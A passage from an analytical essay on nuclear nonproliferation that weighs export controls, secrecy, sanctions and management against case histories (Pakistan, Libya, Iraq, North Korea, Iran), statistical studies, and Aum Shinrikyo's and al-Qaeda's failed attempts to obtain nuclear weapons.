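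Governments have tried to close the gap with "catch-all" rules, which ban the sale of any item, even an ordinary one, if the seller has reason to believe it will help a weapons programme. These rules could obstruct even a simple centrifuge programme, but only after someone has discovered it. The Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957. American intelligence was watching the Soviet weapons programme intensely but kept concluding that the Soviets had no centrifuge plants. Russia told the Americans about these plants about 34 years later. Outsiders were unsure about China's centrifuge work for almost two decades.

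States that bought on the black market were somewhat easier to catch. American intelligence missed Libya's programme for about sixteen years, but a disproportionate share of what it eventually learned concerned Libya's purchases. Kemp concludes that Western agencies detected the smugglers' customers because they were watching the smugglers. Export controls may thus have helped by driving buyers to dealers whom intelligence services could follow, though this was not their designers' main intention. Kemp fears that closing the black market would remove this advantage, because future programmes would then have more reason to develop the technology unobserved at home.

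### Pakistan and the Khan network

France agreed to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant, held up the sale in 1977 under American pressure, and cancelled it the following year. This denied Pakistan the plant, but Pakistan had also been planning an enrichment programme. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* suggests that the American pressure may have led Pakistan to concentrate on enrichment.

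Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took the centrifuge designs for Pakistan's enrichment programme home from Europe in 1975, along with information about suppliers. He had worked for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a European enrichment consortium. Pakistan sent buyers to its embassies to obtain the equipment, and engineers from Canada, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Britain and especially Germany helped. Foreign governments discovered the programme early enough to obstruct some of the purchases, which delayed Pakistan but did not make it abandon the programme.

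Kemp argues that Khan's theft of centrifuge drawings helped delay Pakistan's programme. The drawings were of an advanced machine that was hard to make, and they lacked important manufacturing specifications. Pakistani engineers had to make so many compromises that their version performed worse than the simple machines other countries had developed on their own. Pakistan had begun centrifuge work before Khan's help arrived, and Kemp thinks it would probably have made faster progress without him.

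If that is right, Pakistan lost several years, since it probably could not assemble a bomb until the late 1980s. But the stolen drawings, the blocked purchases and the difficulties of a poor country all slowed the work at the same time, and no available evidence shows how much delay each one caused. Losing the French plant may have delayed Pakistan less than it seems, because the plant would have been under IAEA safeguards, which Pakistan would have had to break openly to use the plutonium in a bomb. The government showed no sign of changing its mind, and American sanctions in 1979 did not stop the programme, so the controls at most delayed Pakistan's bomb.

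Khan then sold centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran, North Korea and possibly China, and offered it to Iraq and Syria. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes this spread, from the Netherlands to Pakistan and on to Khan's customers, as the development that drew attention to enrichment. Most existing controls dealt with sales between states, but Khan relied on private middlemen and firms in several countries. In his introduction to *Moving Beyond Pretense*, Henry Sokolski writes that the United States sat on its intelligence about Khan and acted very late on what it knew of North Korea's enrichment programme. In 2004, the year after Libya exposed the network, the United Nations Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every member state to have export controls on technology for weapons of mass destruction.

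### Libya

Libya is the clearest example of a country that got most of what the controls were meant to keep from it. In 1997 it bought a complete kit for an industrial-scale centrifuge plant from Khan's network, along with blueprints for a bomb. When Muammar Gaddafi gave up the programme in 2003, IAEA inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. In 2005 an American commission on intelligence failures concluded that a state may be able to buy the parts without being able to put them together and make them work.

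Western governments intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts on its way to Libya in October 2003, two months before Gaddafi announced that he would give up his weapons programme. By then Libya had owned other equipment for years but made little use of it. Kemp told MIT News that Libya was one of only one or two countries whose own political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions seem to have held them back. In his chapter, he also blames the poor quality of what Khan sold, since Libya received the same difficult design as Pakistan, again with incomplete documents.

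Export controls may have slowed Libya's programme by cutting it off from legitimate suppliers. Such a supplier would probably have sent engineers to install the plant, train the staff and make repairs, and they would have passed on tacit knowledge that a shipment of parts does not provide. Because of the controls, Libya had to buy from a network that had little reason to see the work through. The size of this effect is uncertain. If Libya could not organise an ordinary engineering project, instructors would have shortened the delay but might not have ended it.

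Libya gave up its weapons programme more for political reasons than because of supply problems. Kemp writes that major sanctions relief, some peaceful nuclear cooperation and better relations with the West were enough. The programme's years without progress may have made that bargain easier for Gaddafi, who had little to give up. This is what supporters of the delay argument would expect, although export controls may have caused only part of the delay.

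### Iraq before 1991

Iraq began its secret weapons programme in earnest after Israel bombed its unfinished reactor in 1981. The attack denied Iraq the reactor but also made Iraqi scientists enthusiastic about building a bomb, according to the political scientist Jacques Hymans. Iraq then pursued enrichment and spent roughly a billion dollars over the decade.

Export controls kept out some goods but did little to stop foreign expertise. The German company H+H sold Iraq equipment and acted as its purchasing agent. *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, from exportcontrols.info, judges that H+H's most important contribution was putting Iraq in touch with German centrifuge experts. German prosecutors learned the details in 1995 and 1996 but brought no further charges against the company's staff. Kemp thinks foreign help clearly sped up centrifuge programmes in only two countries, Iraq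 and South Africa. In both, the help came from experienced German engineers, not from Khan. *Preventing Illegal Exports*, which draws on what inspectors later learned about Iraq's purchases, concludes that supplier governments repeatedly underestimated how determined buyers like Iraq were.

Even so, by 1991 Iraq had made only tiny quantities of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. In 1997 the IAEA estimated that without the Gulf War, Iraq might have had a bomb made from its own material in 1994 at the earliest. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also tried to make a single weapon from highly enriched uranium that France and Russia had supplied for its research reactors, but it made almost no progress. Export controls could not have delayed that work much, because Iraq already had the uranium.

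The controls may still have caused some of the delay. Smuggling takes longer than open purchase, and a buyer on the black market cannot easily complain about a bad part. But Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the war that followed ended the programme, and inspectors later found facilities that routine safeguards had missed. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information about undeclared work and wider access to look for it. The main lesson governments drew from Iraq was about detection, although they also extended export controls to dual-use goods the year after the war.

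### North Korea

Export controls barely affected how North Korea got its first bombs. The country built a small reactor and a reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, largely with its own resources, and made plutonium there. Nautilus Institute's *The DPRK Enrichment Program* (2003) points out that these were large facilities that the IAEA had already monitored. Other governments knew about them but could not make North Korea close them for good.

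Diplomacy caused the best-documented delay. In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium facilities in return for promises of aid and security assurances. The freeze kept the known reactor and reprocessing plant idle until 2002, and North Korea tested its first bomb four years later. No comparable delay to the plutonium programme can be traced to a refused export licence.

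Controls were more relevant to enrichment, which North Korea pursued partly with technology from Khan. Foreign analysts suspected a centrifuge programme because North Koreans had visited Pakistan and bought related materials, but they could not confirm it until North Korea revealed a plant in 2010. Kemp thinks other plants probably exist at unknown locations. The controls may have slowed this programme, but outsiders cannot tell by how much because they do not know when its main stages began and ended.

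North Korea has also become a supplier, and most likely provided the reactor in Syria that Israel destroyed in 2007. Kemp considers North Korea and Iran the most likely sources of a complete centrifuge plant for another state, because they have the technology and little to lose diplomatically. Export controls depend on every capable seller cooperating, and sanctions give an already isolated seller less reason to cooperate.

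### Does foreign help lead to the bomb?

In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig tried to measure the effect of foreign help across many countries. He examined what he calls sensitive nuclear assistance, which means help with designing a weapon, a supply of weapons-grade material, or help with building an enrichment or reprocessing plant. He found that states that received such assistance were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons than similar states that did not.

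Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation*, from the same year, used a much broader measure, covering more than 2,000 agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation that countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they also faced a military threat. If he is right, suppliers should worry about ordinary civilian trade as well as the most sensitive plants.

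One objection to both findings is that governments that want the bomb seek help. Pakistan, for example, wanted a reprocessing plant because it was already interested in weapons. Help and weapons would therefore be correlated even if the help achieved nothing. Researchers can adjust for a country's wealth and its enemies, but they cannot measure how much its leaders want a bomb. Also, very few states have built a bomb, so the results can depend on how a researcher classifies one or two states.

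Fuhrmann's broad measure also combines civilian agreements that covered sensitive plants with others that covered little more than training or a small research reactor, so part of the effect he found may come from the same transfers that Kroenig studied. Miller's argument about detection, described earlier, is another reason to doubt that civilian power programmes increase the overall danger of proliferation.

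Kemp's case histories cast doubt on the assumption that foreign assistance helps a weapons programme. Six countries, including China, India and Pakistan, had centrifuge programmes before they received any, and Kemp thinks these had either already succeeded or would almost certainly have done so alone. Khan's help then sent some buyers in the wrong direction. But Kemp's examples mostly concern stolen or smuggled designs, so they are weaker evidence against Kroenig's finding in cases where an experienced supplier helped openly, as France agreed to do for Pakistan, or sent capable engineers, as happened in Iraq.

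A state that one supplier turns down may find another or build the plant itself, so even a reliable estimate of the effect of nuclear assistance would not show the effect of refusing it. The statistics give reasonable support to strict controls on transfers of enrichment and reprocessing plants, fissile material and hands-on engineering help, but weaker support to restricting nuclear trade in general.

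### Why later programmes took longer

Nuclear weapons projects that began after 1970 succeeded far less often than earlier ones. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans (2013) summarises the evidence from his 2012 book, *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*. He counts seventeen projects to which a country's top leaders were clearly committed. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later succeeded, and those took about seventeen years. Hymans includes Iran's unfinished project among the seven that did not succeed.

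Weapons projects slowed down in the 1970s and 1980s, and defenders of export controls can point out that suppliers began to coordinate in the 1970s. Hymans thinks the controls were too weak at that time to have had such a large effect. He writes that safeguards, inspections and export bans were "quite feeble until the early 1990s," and his main evidence is Iraq's undiscovered programme. He also doesn't think projects slowed because later governments were too poor. The countries whose projects failed had a higher average income per person when they started ($5,520, in 1990 international dollars) than the countries that built the bomb ($3,773).

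Hymans blames management instead. He argues that a nuclear weapons project succeeds when its scientists and engineers can run their own work and make decisions on technical grounds. States with professional bureaucracies tend to allow this. In what he calls neopatrimonial states, a ruler governs through personal loyalty and few institutions can restrain him. Such a ruler interferes in technical decisions, sets impossible deadlines or promotes flatterers, and is likely to interfere more the more he wants the bomb. Most projects before 1970 were in developed countries with professional bureaucracies, while most later ones were in developing countries without them.

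The theory also explains why foreign help sometimes fails. It can speed up a well-run project, but the managers of a badly run one may not be able to tell a good offer from a bad one. In 1948 the Argentine president Juan Perón put an Austrian physicist, Ronald Richter, in charge of a secret project on nuclear fusion. Richter claimed success, and Perón, who had by then lost the support of Argentina's physicists, announced it to the world. Richter had misread his own experiment. In Yugoslavia, Josip Broz Tito sent young scientists to the best Western laboratories and later ordered a bomb. Many of them stayed abroad, and some who returned worked against the project.

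Slower work, whatever its cause, probably doesn't fully explain why later projects failed. Suppose, as in the earlier model of delay, that governments cancel projects at a constant annual rate, and that every project after 1970 needed seventeen years. A rate of about 7% a year would then leave three projects in ten to finish. At that rate, each of the seven earlier projects would have had about a 61% chance of finishing in seven years, and all seven would have had only about a 3% chance of doing so. But the seventeen-year average covers only projects that succeeded, and the others might have needed longer. If later projects typically needed thirty years, a lower cancellation rate would leave three in ten to finish, and the chance that all seven earlier projects would finish rises to about 14%. The figures therefore suggest, but don't prove, that governments also became more likely to give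 up or be stopped, which neither bad management nor export controls would fully explain.

### Cases that tell the explanations apart

Most of the slow programmes suffered from both poor management and export controls, so their records do not show how much each contributed to the delay. Rulers who interfered with their engineers often also had to buy from smugglers. Hymans himself lists Iraq's dependence on "unreliable and exploitative foreign suppliers" among the reasons for its failure, but Iraq relied on such suppliers partly because it could not buy the same goods openly. Kemp similarly says that technology barriers can make a state's internal weaknesses worse. North Korea had an extremely personal dictatorship and very little legal access to nuclear technology, so both explanations would predict its slow progress.

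The informative cases are badly managed programmes with good access to supplies and well-managed programmes without it. Libya is the closest example of the first kind. It had a complete set of equipment and six years to use it, but made almost no progress. This is strong evidence that equipment alone was not enough, although the test is imperfect because Khan's designs had defects and Libya lacked instructors.

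China is Hymans's best example of the second kind. It was poor, isolated and politically turbulent, yet it tested a bomb in 1964, nine years after starting and three years ahead of its own schedule. Hymans credits Nie Rongzhen, the general in charge, who protected his scientists from political interference and described himself as their servant. Hymans argues that if Nie had been merely competent, the project would still have been under way when the Cultural Revolution began in 1966, and would probably have stalled. But China had received substantial Soviet help before the two countries fell out, so the case is better evidence that a good manager can overcome the loss of a supplier than that he never needs one.

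South Africa's project came after 1970 and faced growing international isolation, yet it moved much faster than the seventeen-year average. The prime minister approved the first devices in 1974, and by about the end of the decade the country had enough highly enriched uranium for one. This suggests that the controls of the 1970s could not by themselves hold back a capable state for long. But South Africa's speed also reflects its own uranium supply and the enrichment research it had begun before deciding to build a weapon.

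South Korea's cancelled purchase of a French reprocessing plant is still the best case for export controls. Its government was organised enough to run a large industrial programme, so bad management does not explain why it did not build a bomb. Pakistan lost a French plant in much the same way and built the bomb with centrifuges instead, but the United States had far less leverage over Pakistan than over South Korea.

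## Whether the credit can be divided among the causes

Losing the French reprocessing plant held back South Korea's weapons programme only because the United States had the leverage to block the sale and South Korea could not quickly build a plant of its own. Both causes were necessary, so it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the credit.

The nuclear record as a whole raises the same difficulty. A state gets the bomb only if it tries and the attempt succeeds. Security guarantees mainly affect whether it tries. Secrecy and export controls lower its chance of success and can also discourage it from trying, because a government that expects years of refused licences may never begin. The probability of trying is multiplied by the probability of success, so the effect of any one measure depends on which others are already in place.

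### An example with forty states

Suppose that forty states could start a nuclear weapons programme. The expected number that get the bomb is 40 × P(try) × P(succeed if trying). The probabilities in the table are invented, and "controls" means secrecy and export controls together.

| Measures in place | P(try) | P(succeed if trying) | States that try | States that get the bomb | Programmes that fail |
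|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls and guarantees | 0.30 | 0.40 | 12 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Guarantees only | 0.40 | 0.60 | 16 | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| Controls only | 0.60 | 0.40 | 24 | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| Neither | 0.75 | 0.60 | 30 | 18.0 | 12.0 |

If guarantees already exist, adding controls lowers the number of nuclear-armed states from 9.6 to 4.8, so the controls prevent 4.8 cases. Without guarantees, adding the same controls lowers the number from 18 to 9.6 and prevents 8.4 cases. The controls prevent more cases without guarantees because more states are trying to build the bomb. Likewise, guarantees prevent 4.8 cases if they are added after the controls and 8.4 if they are added before.

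Together the two measures prevent 13.2 cases. Crediting each measure with the cases it prevents when added to the other gives a total of only 9.6, while crediting each with the cases it prevents alone gives 16.8, more than the two prevent together. The lower total omits 3.6 cases, roughly those that either measure could have prevented alone. Averaging each measure's two figures gives it 6.6 cases, and these shares sum to 13.2. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It is a reasonable way to split a bill, but no policy change in the table would add or remove 6.6 nuclear-armed states.

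Which figure matters depends on the question. A government estimating the effect of scrapping its controls while keeping its alliances needs the smaller one, 4.8. So does anyone judging the historical record, because the alliances existed anyway. The larger figure would matter to a government that had neither controls nor alliances and was considering controls alone.

Measures can also reinforce each other, so that each has more effect when the other is already in place. If controls only delay programmes and political pressure ends the delayed ones, controls prevent very little on their own and more when added to existing pressure. The historical record probably includes both this pattern and the opposite one, in which one measure makes another less necessary. West Germany, with its strong American guarantee, might well have remained without nuclear weapons whether or not there were export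 controls. In South Korea, the refusal of a plant and the pressure from an ally each depended on the other.

Credit is also hard to divide between secrecy and export controls. Export controls had less left to restrict once Zippe's centrifuge reports were public, so some of their apparent weakness came from the loss of secrecy.

### Programmes that never began

Historians can study only the programmes that governments started. In the example, adding controls to guarantees halves the number of nuclear-armed states, but the number of failed programmes rises only from 6.4 to 7.2. The controls make a larger share of programmes fail, but they also discourage four states from starting one, so there are fewer programmes to fail. A historian who counted only failed programmes would find less than one extra and might conclude that the controls had hardly mattered.

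This is a selection effect, in which the cases a researcher can observe are not a fair sample of those a policy influenced. The political scientist Nicholas Miller applies the idea to American sanctions in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). In the late 1970s Congress wrote the threat of sanctions into law, and the United States began to impose them regularly on states that sought the bomb. Miller finds that sanctions have since failed to halt programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting.

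In his account, leaders weigh the risk of sanctions before starting a weapons programme. Those whose economy and security depend heavily on the United States have the most to lose, so they do not start one. The governments that do are insulated and inward-looking, and sanctions have little effect on them. Suppose ten governments consider building a bomb, the threat of sanctions deters eight, and sanctions then fail to stop the other two. The policy has prevented eight programmes, but a list of sanctions episodes would include only the two failures.

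Miller supports this with a statistical analysis of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a dataset of American sanctions episodes, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. In an ISSF roundtable on his later book about American policy, reviewers largely accepted his case. Julia MacDonald, one of the reviewers, called his emphasis on American sanctions since the mid-1970s "convincing and supported by a significant body of evidence".

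Miller's argument does more than count missing programmes as successes, a method that could defend almost any policy. It also predicts that the governments still starting programmes after the late 1970s should be those with few ties to the United States. Libya and North Korea fit this prediction well. Taiwan fits less well, because few governments depended more on the United States, yet it secretly resumed its work on reprocessing in the 1980s, when the threat was supposed to be credible. Miller could answer that Taiwan was reviving an old programme rather than starting a new one.

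Etel Solingen's theory about leaders who need foreign markets predicts much the same pattern without giving sanctions the main role. Such leaders would have reasons to avoid the bomb even if Congress had passed no law. The two explanations are hard to separate, because the fear of losing foreign markets is partly a fear of sanctions.

Export controls and secrecy could also have had hidden successes of this kind. If so, the states that most needed foreign equipment or information should have gone without a bomb, and those that could manage alone should have built one. The record does not fit this pattern well. West Germany, Canada and Switzerland never built a bomb, while Pakistan and North Korea built one with far weaker industries. Hidden deterrence by sanctions is more plausible, because many of the states that never built a bomb have a great deal to lose from being sanctioned.

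### What the statistical studies find

Political scientists have tried to separate the causes by comparing many countries over many years. Each observation is usually one country in one year, such as Brazil in 1975, and the researcher looks for conditions that make a weapons programme more likely.

Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, built a dataset that divides the path to the bomb into three stages. They used hazard models, which estimate the chance that a country will reach a stage in a given year if it has not already done so, and multinomial logit, which estimates how likely a country is to be at each stage. They found that proliferation was strongly associated with a country's level of economic development and the external threats it faced. It was also associated with lacking a great power's security guarantee and having weak ties to the world economy.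 Most of these are demand-side factors, but economic development also affects what a country can build.

Jo and Gartzke's 2007 study resembles the forty-state example more closely. They analysed whether a state had a weapons programme separately from whether it had weapons, and allowed for a state normally needing a programme to get weapons. Security concerns helped to explain both outcomes. Technological capability also helped to explain which states had programmes, while economic capacity and domestic politics helped to explain which had weapons. NPT members were less likely to start a programme, but Jo and Gartzke did not find that the treaty had reduced proliferation worldwide.

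Those last two findings are compatible if the treaty mostly attracted states that did not want the bomb. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains why the treaty's effect is hard to isolate. Some governments joined gladly because they had no interest in nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian technology. Others wanted the bomb but joined under pressure from allies, and were then held back by inspections and the threat of punishment. In a few countries, a later government may have regretted joining but feared that leaving would reveal its plans.

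The treaty restrained only the governments that wanted the bomb, but the data do not distinguish them from other members. Governments' own statements cannot reliably identify them either, because those that want a bomb have good reason to deny it. The ideal test would compare the real world with one without the NPT, and the next best would assign membership to countries at random. Since neither is possible, CSIS suggests that the treaty's effect may be a "fundamentally unidentified question", a term from the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke for a question that no available data could answer.

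Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most serious attempt to get around this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, given its circumstances. They then matched members with non-members that looked very similar, including in this estimated likelihood, and compared how often each group pursued nuclear weapons. The estimated annual probability of pursuing them was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it.

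Matching can account only for differences that researchers can measure, which excludes a government's secret wish for a bomb. According to CSIS, Fuhrmann and Lupu's checks indicate that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result. Smaller ones could still inflate the estimated effect. Of the thirteen earlier statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu surveyed, six associated the treaty with less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

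Even a perfect estimate of the treaty's effect would not show how much the controls achieved, because membership combines a pledge, inspections, access to civilian technology and penalties for cheating. A companion article, CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, points out that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. Inspections, penalties and countries' own decisions about whether to join could each account for part of that record.

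### How far the numbers can be trusted

In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016), the political scientist Mark Bell applied three methods to 31 variables that earlier statistical studies had treated as important. Extreme bounds analysis reruns a regression with many combinations of other variables to see whether a result holds. Cross-validation fits a model to part of the data and checks how well it predicts the rest. Random forests combine many decision trees, which repeatedly split the data into groups, so they can detect causes that matter only in combination.

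Most of the 31 possible causes Bell tested did not strongly explain the existing pattern of proliferation, and even more failed to improve predictions. One likely reason is that, by Bleek's count, only seventeen states have ever launched a programme. Researchers can turn these programmes into thousands of yearly observations, but an observation of Pakistan in 1981 adds little to one from 1980.

Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, agree with most of Bell's criticisms but stress that a weak correlation does not show that a cause is absent, because the variable may measure that cause poorly. Researchers often test Solingen's theory using trade as a share of a country's economy, but the theory is about which political coalition holds power. South Korea's President Park, for example, adopted an outward-looking economic policy in 1964, when the country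 still traded very little.

A cause can also have effects that cancel out. The civilian nuclear energy programmes that Miller studied add capability but also bring monitoring and exposure to sanctions. A regression could find that these programmes make no difference overall even if each of these effects is large.

Solingen and Malnight's most important objection here concerns causes that depend on each other. Most of the models add up the separate effects of their variables. Solingen and Malnight argue that a model's average effects are "relatively useless" unless it includes terms for how the variables interact. In the forty-state example, an additive model with equal amounts of data from all four worlds would estimate that controls prevent 6.6 cases, but the correct figure is 4.8 in a world with guarantees and 8.4 in one without them. A hazard model would do better because it works with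 proportions, and the controls cut the total by about half in both worlds. But turning a proportion into a number of states requires knowing how many would have built the bomb without the controls, and that number is in dispute.

The causes may also have changed over time. Jeffrey Kaplow, a political scientist, objects that most studies assume the same causes operated in 2010 as in 1945, although nuclear technology became easier to get and the NPT took effect in between. He therefore builds models from one period and tests how well they predict others. In a 2016 project, *Predicting Proliferation* (also the title of Yusuf's survey of forecasts), he and Gartzke used statistical learning to compare theories by how accurately they predict cases not used to build the models.

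Regressions that compare countries are especially unsuited to measuring the effect of secrecy, because American classification rules kept weapons information from almost every foreign government at once, leaving little variation between countries. The regressions give moderate support to the view that threats, alliances and economic ties influenced who sought the bomb, but they provide almost no evidence on whether secrecy limited its spread. The case for or against secrecy has to rest on the histories of individual programmes.

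### Iran

Iran is the current test of what can stop a state from building nuclear weapons once it knows how to enrich uranium. It bought centrifuge technology from Khan's network and then learned to make and run the machines itself. By 2025 it had enriched uranium to 60% uranium-235, when most power reactors need less than 5%. Classification can no longer keep that knowledge from Iran, and refusing to export centrifuges does little to stop a state that makes its own. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites, and by April 2026 the two countries were fighting a larger war against it.

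In terms of the forty-state example, bombing lowers the chance that an attempt will succeed. It destroys equipment and makes rebuilding dangerous, because the attackers may return. It can also raise the chance that the government will try. If bombing lowers the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.4, an increase in the chance of trying from 0.4 to 0.6 cancels the benefit.

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear policy specialist at Harvard, fears that something like this has happened. At a panel on 15 April 2026, summarised in Russia Matters' *Belfer Center's Inaugural Carnesale Convenings Probe the Future of Nuclear Non-Proliferation* (2026), he said that the war had set back Iran's nuclear programme but "greatly increased" its incentive to build a weapon. He thought an Iranian bomb within a decade was more likely than it had been a year earlier. This is one expert's judgement, made during the war and without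 figures, but it has a precedent in Iraq's response to the Israeli attack of 1981.

Force may also have made a future programme harder to detect. According to Fakti, a Bulgarian news site, the Iranian government claims that the strikes disrupted the conditions for normal cooperation with the IAEA and that it cannot carry out every inspection procedure as it did before. Foreign intelligence services may still notice new construction, but counting enriched uranium requires inspectors on the ground. A state that already has enriched uranium also needs a much smaller plant to produce weapons-grade material than one starting from natural uranium.

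Iran has so far stayed in the NPT, though some of its politicians want to leave. In September 2026 lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill to parliament's presiding board, according to *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV. The United States was still at war with Iran in October, according to Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026). On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, called on the authorities to discuss withdrawal and review the country's defence doctrine.

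The threat from outside may have eased slightly by then. In *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026), Euronews judged on 13 November that the result of the American midterm elections had made a new full-scale attack less likely for the time being. It also reported an intense debate in Iranian society and among those in power.

On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the Iranian parliament's national security committee, said that parliament would urgently pass a law to withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) once the state's leadership decided on withdrawal. TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* quotes him as calling this "a state-level decision". The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the Kremlin does not want Iran to leave. As of 24 November no decision to withdraw had been reported. The foreign ministry's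 spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said that the ministry had not been told of one and that Iran still considered itself bound by the treaty, Fakti reported.

Iran's continued membership does not show that the treaty is restraining it. The government may be keeping the threat of withdrawal as a bargaining tool, and Iranian officials' statements are partly meant for foreign governments. Leaving would still harm Iran, because other states would see that it wanted the option of a bomb and might have a reason to attack again. But Iran has less to lose by leaving than most members do, because it has already suffered both sanctions and bombing.

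This fits Miller's finding that sanctions rarely stop a programme already under way. Sanctions give a government a reason to stop only if it believes stopping will end them. Miller (2019) therefore recommended making relief prompt and meaningful. He also suggested putting nonproliferation ahead of other disputes, even if that sometimes meant lifting sanctions unrelated to nuclear weapons. Similarly, a government that expects to be bombed again whatever it does gains little safety by giving up its programme.

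The dispute has also affected the treaty's other members. They meet every few years to review it, and the May 2026 conference deadlocked over Iran and ended without agreement. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also failed over a single regional issue, and argues that they should not focus on such issues. A failed conference leaves every member's legal obligations in place, so it is weak evidence that the treaty is collapsing. Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms control negotiator, had argued at the April panel that the United States and its partners could make progress without a consensus document.

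Iran's example to other states could matter more than the conference. Graham Allison told the same panel that the United States would not have attacked Iran if Iran had been "North Korea", meaning that it already had nuclear weapons. A government that agrees has a stronger reason to want the bomb. But Bunn pointed out that the war also showed the danger of enriching uranium, and that a few warheads deter nobody until a state can protect and deliver them.

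Russia Matters reports that Bunn bet there would still be nine nuclear-armed states at the end of the next decade, and Allison bet there would not. If Bunn wins, Iran will not have built a bomb, but the damage to its plants, the threat of further strikes, sanctions, the treaty and its leaders' own choices will all be plausible reasons.

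## Why no non-state group is known to have had a bomb

Unlike a government, a terrorist group could not build plants to make fissile material. To have a bomb, it would have to steal or buy the material, or get a finished weapon.

No non-state group is confirmed to have had a nuclear weapon, which is a weaker claim than that none ever has. Osama bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist in November 2001 that al-Qaeda had nuclear weapons as a deterrent, and his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, said that it had bought "some suitcase bombs". RAND's *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor* (2005), a study for the US Air Force, notes that American and allied officials had neither confirmed nor refuted al-Zawahiri's claim. The claim was probably false, because nobody has found such a weapon, small bombs need constant maintenance, and al-Qaeda has not used one in the twenty-five years since, but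 this is an inference from a lack of evidence. It is much more certain that no group has ever exploded a nuclear weapon, because nobody could hide the explosion.

### Aum Shinrikyo

RAND's researchers chose to study Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda because no other groups had shown as much commitment to getting nuclear weapons. Aum was a Japanese religious movement whose leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that a nuclear war between the United States and Japan would bring about Armageddon and that only his followers would survive. He turned to violence after Aum did badly in Japan's 1990 election. Aum was rich and recruited more than 300 scientists by promising them money and freedom to do original research. Most had trained in medicine or biology, and none was clearly a nuclear physicist.

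Aum hoped to buy a weapon in Russia. Asahara led a delegation there in 1992, and Oleg Lobov, the head of Russia's Security Council, reportedly received between $500,000 and $1 million from the movement. Lobov later said Aum's charitable image had deceived him. Kiyohide Hayakawa, a senior member, made eight trips to Russia in 1994 and wrote in his notebook, "Nuclear warhead. How much?" It is unclear whether the note referred to an actual negotiation. The Carnegie Endowment (2001) reports that Aum recruited thousands of Russians, including staff of the Kurchatov Institute, a leading nuclear research centre. Even so, nobody is known to have sold Aum a weapon or fissile material.

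In 1993 Aum also bought an Australian sheep farm, partly to mine uranium, but found little. Even a rich deposit would have left it far from a bomb, because it had no way to enrich the uranium. Asahara had prophesied that Armageddon would begin in 1995, and Aum's chemical weapons were much further along than its nuclear effort. That year his followers released sarin, a nerve gas, on the Tokyo subway. The Japanese and Russian authorities then broke up the movement, which had never acquired fissile material.

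### Al-Qaeda

Bin Laden called acquiring weapons to defend Muslims a religious duty, and he wanted to damage the United States as much as possible. According to RAND, al-Qaeda had possibly hundreds of millions of dollars and a safe base, first in Sudan and then in Afghanistan. A former member, Jamal al-Fadl, testified in an American court that the group was willing to pay $1.5 million for uranium offered in Sudan in 1993. He did not know whether the sale went through. Other sellers cheated al-Qaeda with low-grade reactor fuel and with "Red Mercury", a supposed bomb material that usually turned out to be radioactive waste or nonexistent.

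In Afghanistan, bin Laden sought help from Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a veteran of Pakistan's civilian nuclear programme. According to reports, bin Laden said he could get radioactive material, but Mahmood told him it was no use for a nuclear weapon. After the American-led invasion of 2001, soldiers and journalists found documents on nuclear weapons at sites linked to al-Qaeda. David Albright, an American nuclear analyst, examined some of them and concluded that the designs would not have worked and that the group had not got beyond theory. Searchers found no fissile material. Al-Qaeda thus stopped at about the same point as Aum, and it lost its base in the invasion.

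Sources disagree about how hard al-Qaeda tried to get a bomb. Econlib (2011) quotes the political scientist John Mueller as saying that a computer seized in Afghanistan in 2001 indicated a budget of $2,000 to $4,000 for research on weapons of mass destruction, nearly all of it for crude chemical weapons. That is far less than the $1.5 million of 1993, though one computer may not show everything the group spent.

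Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who led the American government's inquiry into al-Qaeda's capabilities, thinks the group was patient and more sophisticated than most people believe. Deccan Herald quotes him as arguing that if its leaders had wanted small-scale attacks with such weapons, "there is little doubt they could have done so". He infers that they were waiting to carry out a larger attack. But the lack of small attacks could also mean that the group found even those difficult.

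### How little two failures prove

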